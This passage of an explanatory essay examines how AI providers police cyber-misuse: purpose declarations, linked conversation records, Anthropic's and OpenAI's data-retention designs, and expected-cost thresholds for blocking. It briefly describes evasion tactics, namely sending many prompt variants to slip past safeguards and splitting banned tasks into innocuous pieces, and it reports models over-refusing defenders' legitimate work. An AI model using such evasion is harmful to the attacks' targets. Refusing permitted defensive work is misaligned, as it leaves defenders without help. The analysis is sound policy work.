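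Declarations also take up honest users' time and reveal confidential information about their clients. Plans can change, for instance when a tester finds a server that nobody mentioned. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates a task. They suggest authorizing limited exploration first and requiring separate approval for anything beyond it. That seems sensible, provided the requests are rare enough for people to read them.

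Anthropic's programme uses declarations for work on behalf of customers. A security firm must register each service separately, explain who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off. Registering services takes much less work than declaring every job, but it provides far less information about each job.

### Linking records over time

An overseer can recognize some plans only by comparing several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then later asks in another conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could be routine, but together they might suggest a planned attack.

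How much the combination reveals depends on how often honest users ask both questions. In the earlier example, the odds that an exploit session was malicious were 1 to 249 before any other evidence. If the same odds apply to users, a question with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of malice to about 4%, and one with a ratio of 8 raises it to about 3%. If the two questions are independent, together they raise it to about 24%.

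But a hired tester often has to find a weakness, get in and avoid detection, so testers are likely to ask both questions too. If the pair is only 15 times as common among malicious users, the probability is about 6%. An overseer who links conversations may therefore learn that somebody is planning an intrusion, but not whether the target's owner agreed to it. That is still useful, because the overseer can then ask for the scope.

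Records can be linked only if someone keeps them. Many businesses had used AI models under zero data retention, in which the provider discards each request after processing it. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping these customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained data. A small group of reviewers can read flagged content, and a log they can't alter records each access.

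These protections limit the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. If reviewers read every session the detector flagged in the earlier example, they would read 249 legitimate sessions to find 16 malicious ones. Some of the legitimate sessions might contain medical records or a law firm's advice to a client, which the customer may have promised to keep confidential.

In August, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how customers keep the conversations on their own systems or encrypt them with keys that only they hold. Automated software looks for patterns across the conversations and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any risk it finds. Even when the software finds a risk, OpenAI's staff can't read the conversations unless the customer chooses to share them for an appeal.

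Anthropic expected its data retention requirement to be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company was backing away from the requirement by September, after customers objected. The replacement lets customers store the records themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

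A bank's security team is well placed to notice that someone has stolen an employee's login, and it can ask the employee what happened. But if the whole company is a front for attackers, a warning sent to the company reaches the attackers. With OpenAI's system, OpenAI still learns of the risk, but the staff who decide what to do can't read the conversation to check whether the alarm is false. Both designs therefore work better if the provider has already verified the customer.

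Anthropic let eligible customers use zero retention until the new system was ready, and that system was still not generally available in early December. For those customers, the company apparently gave up some of the checks across conversations that it had called essential, which suggests how strong the commercial pressure for privacy can be.

Linked records will still miss attackers who spread their questions over several companies. A 30-day record may also be too short to catch a patient attacker such as Volt Typhoon, which stayed in some networks for years.

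### How likely must harm be before blocking?

After collecting all this evidence, the overseer still has to decide whether to act on it. Let *p* be the probability that a session is malicious, *M* the cost of letting a malicious session through, and *W* the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

$$pM > (1-p)W, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{M}{W} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

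In the earlier example, 16 of the 265 flagged sessions were malicious, a precision of about 6%. If the overseer has to treat all the flagged sessions alike, blocking them is worthwhile only if missing a malicious session does more than 249/16, or about 16, times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. That ratio seems easy to justify for help with stealing a hospital's records, but it may not be for help with defacing a hobby website.

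The overseer can often do better by dividing the flagged sessions by score. Suppose that 65 of them have high scores and include 13 malicious ones, while the other 200 include only three. Blocking the first group is worthwhile if a miss is more than four times as harmful as a wrong block, but blocking the second is worthwhile only if a miss is about 66 times as harmful. If a miss is actually 20 times as harmful, the overseer should block the first group and allow the second, even though blocking all 265 would be better than blocking none. Similarly, the wider safety margin discussed earlier needed a ratio of about 1,000 because it added very few malicious sessions to those already blocked.

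The threshold should also depend on what the company knows about the user. Suppose that verification makes malicious users ten times rarer, so that one exploit session in 2,500 is malicious. If the same detector, with its likelihood ratio of 16, flags a session, the chance that the session is malicious is then about 0.6%. A miss would have to do about 156 times as much harm as a wrong block to justify blocking. This is a good reason to relax the safeguards for verified users, but the company should check that malicious users are that rare among them.

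An overseer can ask for the written scope instead of blocking. Suppose asking does an honest user a twentieth as much harm as a block and turns away half of the malicious users. Asking in all 265 flagged sessions is then worthwhile if a miss does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong block. An overseer can therefore ask questions on evidence far too weak to justify a block.

The harms are harder to estimate than the probabilities. *M* should include only the harm that blocking would prevent, which may be small if the attacker can get the same help from another model. *W* includes harm to other people as well as the user's annoyance, because a delayed repair can leave a company's customers exposed to attack. The company that chooses the threshold suffers only part of either harm. It may block too much if it expects to be blamed for attacks, or too little if it expects customers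 to leave. If it published the ratio it uses, other people could at least dispute it.

### The case for leaving purpose alone

An overseer could avoid most of this by restricting the most dangerous types of activity for everyone, regardless of purpose. Users could learn in advance what is allowed, and inventing a good purpose wouldn't get them an exception. The overseer wouldn't need their passports, their clients' names or a month of their conversations. It could treat a self-taught researcher the same way as a large company, and its errors would be easier to measure.

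The threshold calculation supports such a rule when a miss would be extremely harmful. Suppose a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong block. The overseer should then block anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious. In the DNA section, 95% of legitimate and 10% of malicious customers passed the document check. If the odds that a user is malicious start at 1 to 249, a user who passes that check still has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of being malicious, more than four times the threshold. The overseer would block users whether or not they passed, so it has no reason to collect the documents.

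A ban on a type of activity also applies to credentialed people who have bad intentions and to anyone using a stolen account. The Mythos leak would have mattered much less if nobody could have used the model for the most harmful kinds of work.

Anthropic already has some rules of this kind. Even in its Specialized tier, it prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working) and damage in the physical world. The list also includes extortion and requests with a stated malicious purpose, so it isn't purely a list of types of action.

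Such bans work only as well as the software that recognises the banned types of action. Helton, for example, got ransomware from a model that wasn't supposed to write it. Attackers can also split a forbidden task into pieces that look permitted, so the overseer may still need linked records, which would bring some of the same loss of privacy.

The larger objection is the burden on defenders, who need to do many of the same things as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models have refused many defenders' requests at high rates, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Helton was doing ordinary security research when he was blocked for asking about new settings for scripts that run automatically during programming.

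The work lost to blocking can be valuable. The technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't managed after weeks of occasional effort. He is a customer quoted in OpenAI's own announcement, so the result may not be typical. But if such work leads to the repair of widely used software, blocking it leaves everyone who uses that software at risk.

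### Where each approach fits

Rules based on an action's type work well for the least and most risky activities. Nearly everyone who asks for help installing a patch or reading a log should get it, and the burden of checking their identity would outweigh any harm it prevented. Very few people need working code that destroys data on thousands of machines, and one mistake could do enormous damage, so it makes sense to ban help with it for everyone, even though the ban will occasionally stop a legitimate researcher.

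Penetration testing and exploit development are in between. They can do serious harm, but defenders do them every day, and a ban would leave flaws for attackers to find. Verified access suits these activities, ideally limited to a scope that the target's owner has confirmed. Researchers who don't belong to an organization also need a way to get access, because some of them find important flaws. One possibility is to give them more help with systems that have public bug-bounty programmes, where the owner has already given permission.

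For agents that work on a user's own systems, precise permissions are usually more useful than knowing who the user is or what purpose they declare. The company can limit which files and servers the agent may reach, and require it to ask before going beyond them. Some actions, such as sending passwords to strangers, can still be off limits whatever the user wants.

Asking staff to declare a purpose suits databases they have to use every day, such as police and medical records. A hospital can't forbid doctors to open patients' files, and almost everyone who opens one has a valid login. But it can ask for a reason that someone can check against the appointment book.

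Linked records are most useful for detecting slow attacks made of ordinary steps. Because they also reduce privacy, an overseer should use them mainly where the possible harm is serious, and delete records it no longer needs.
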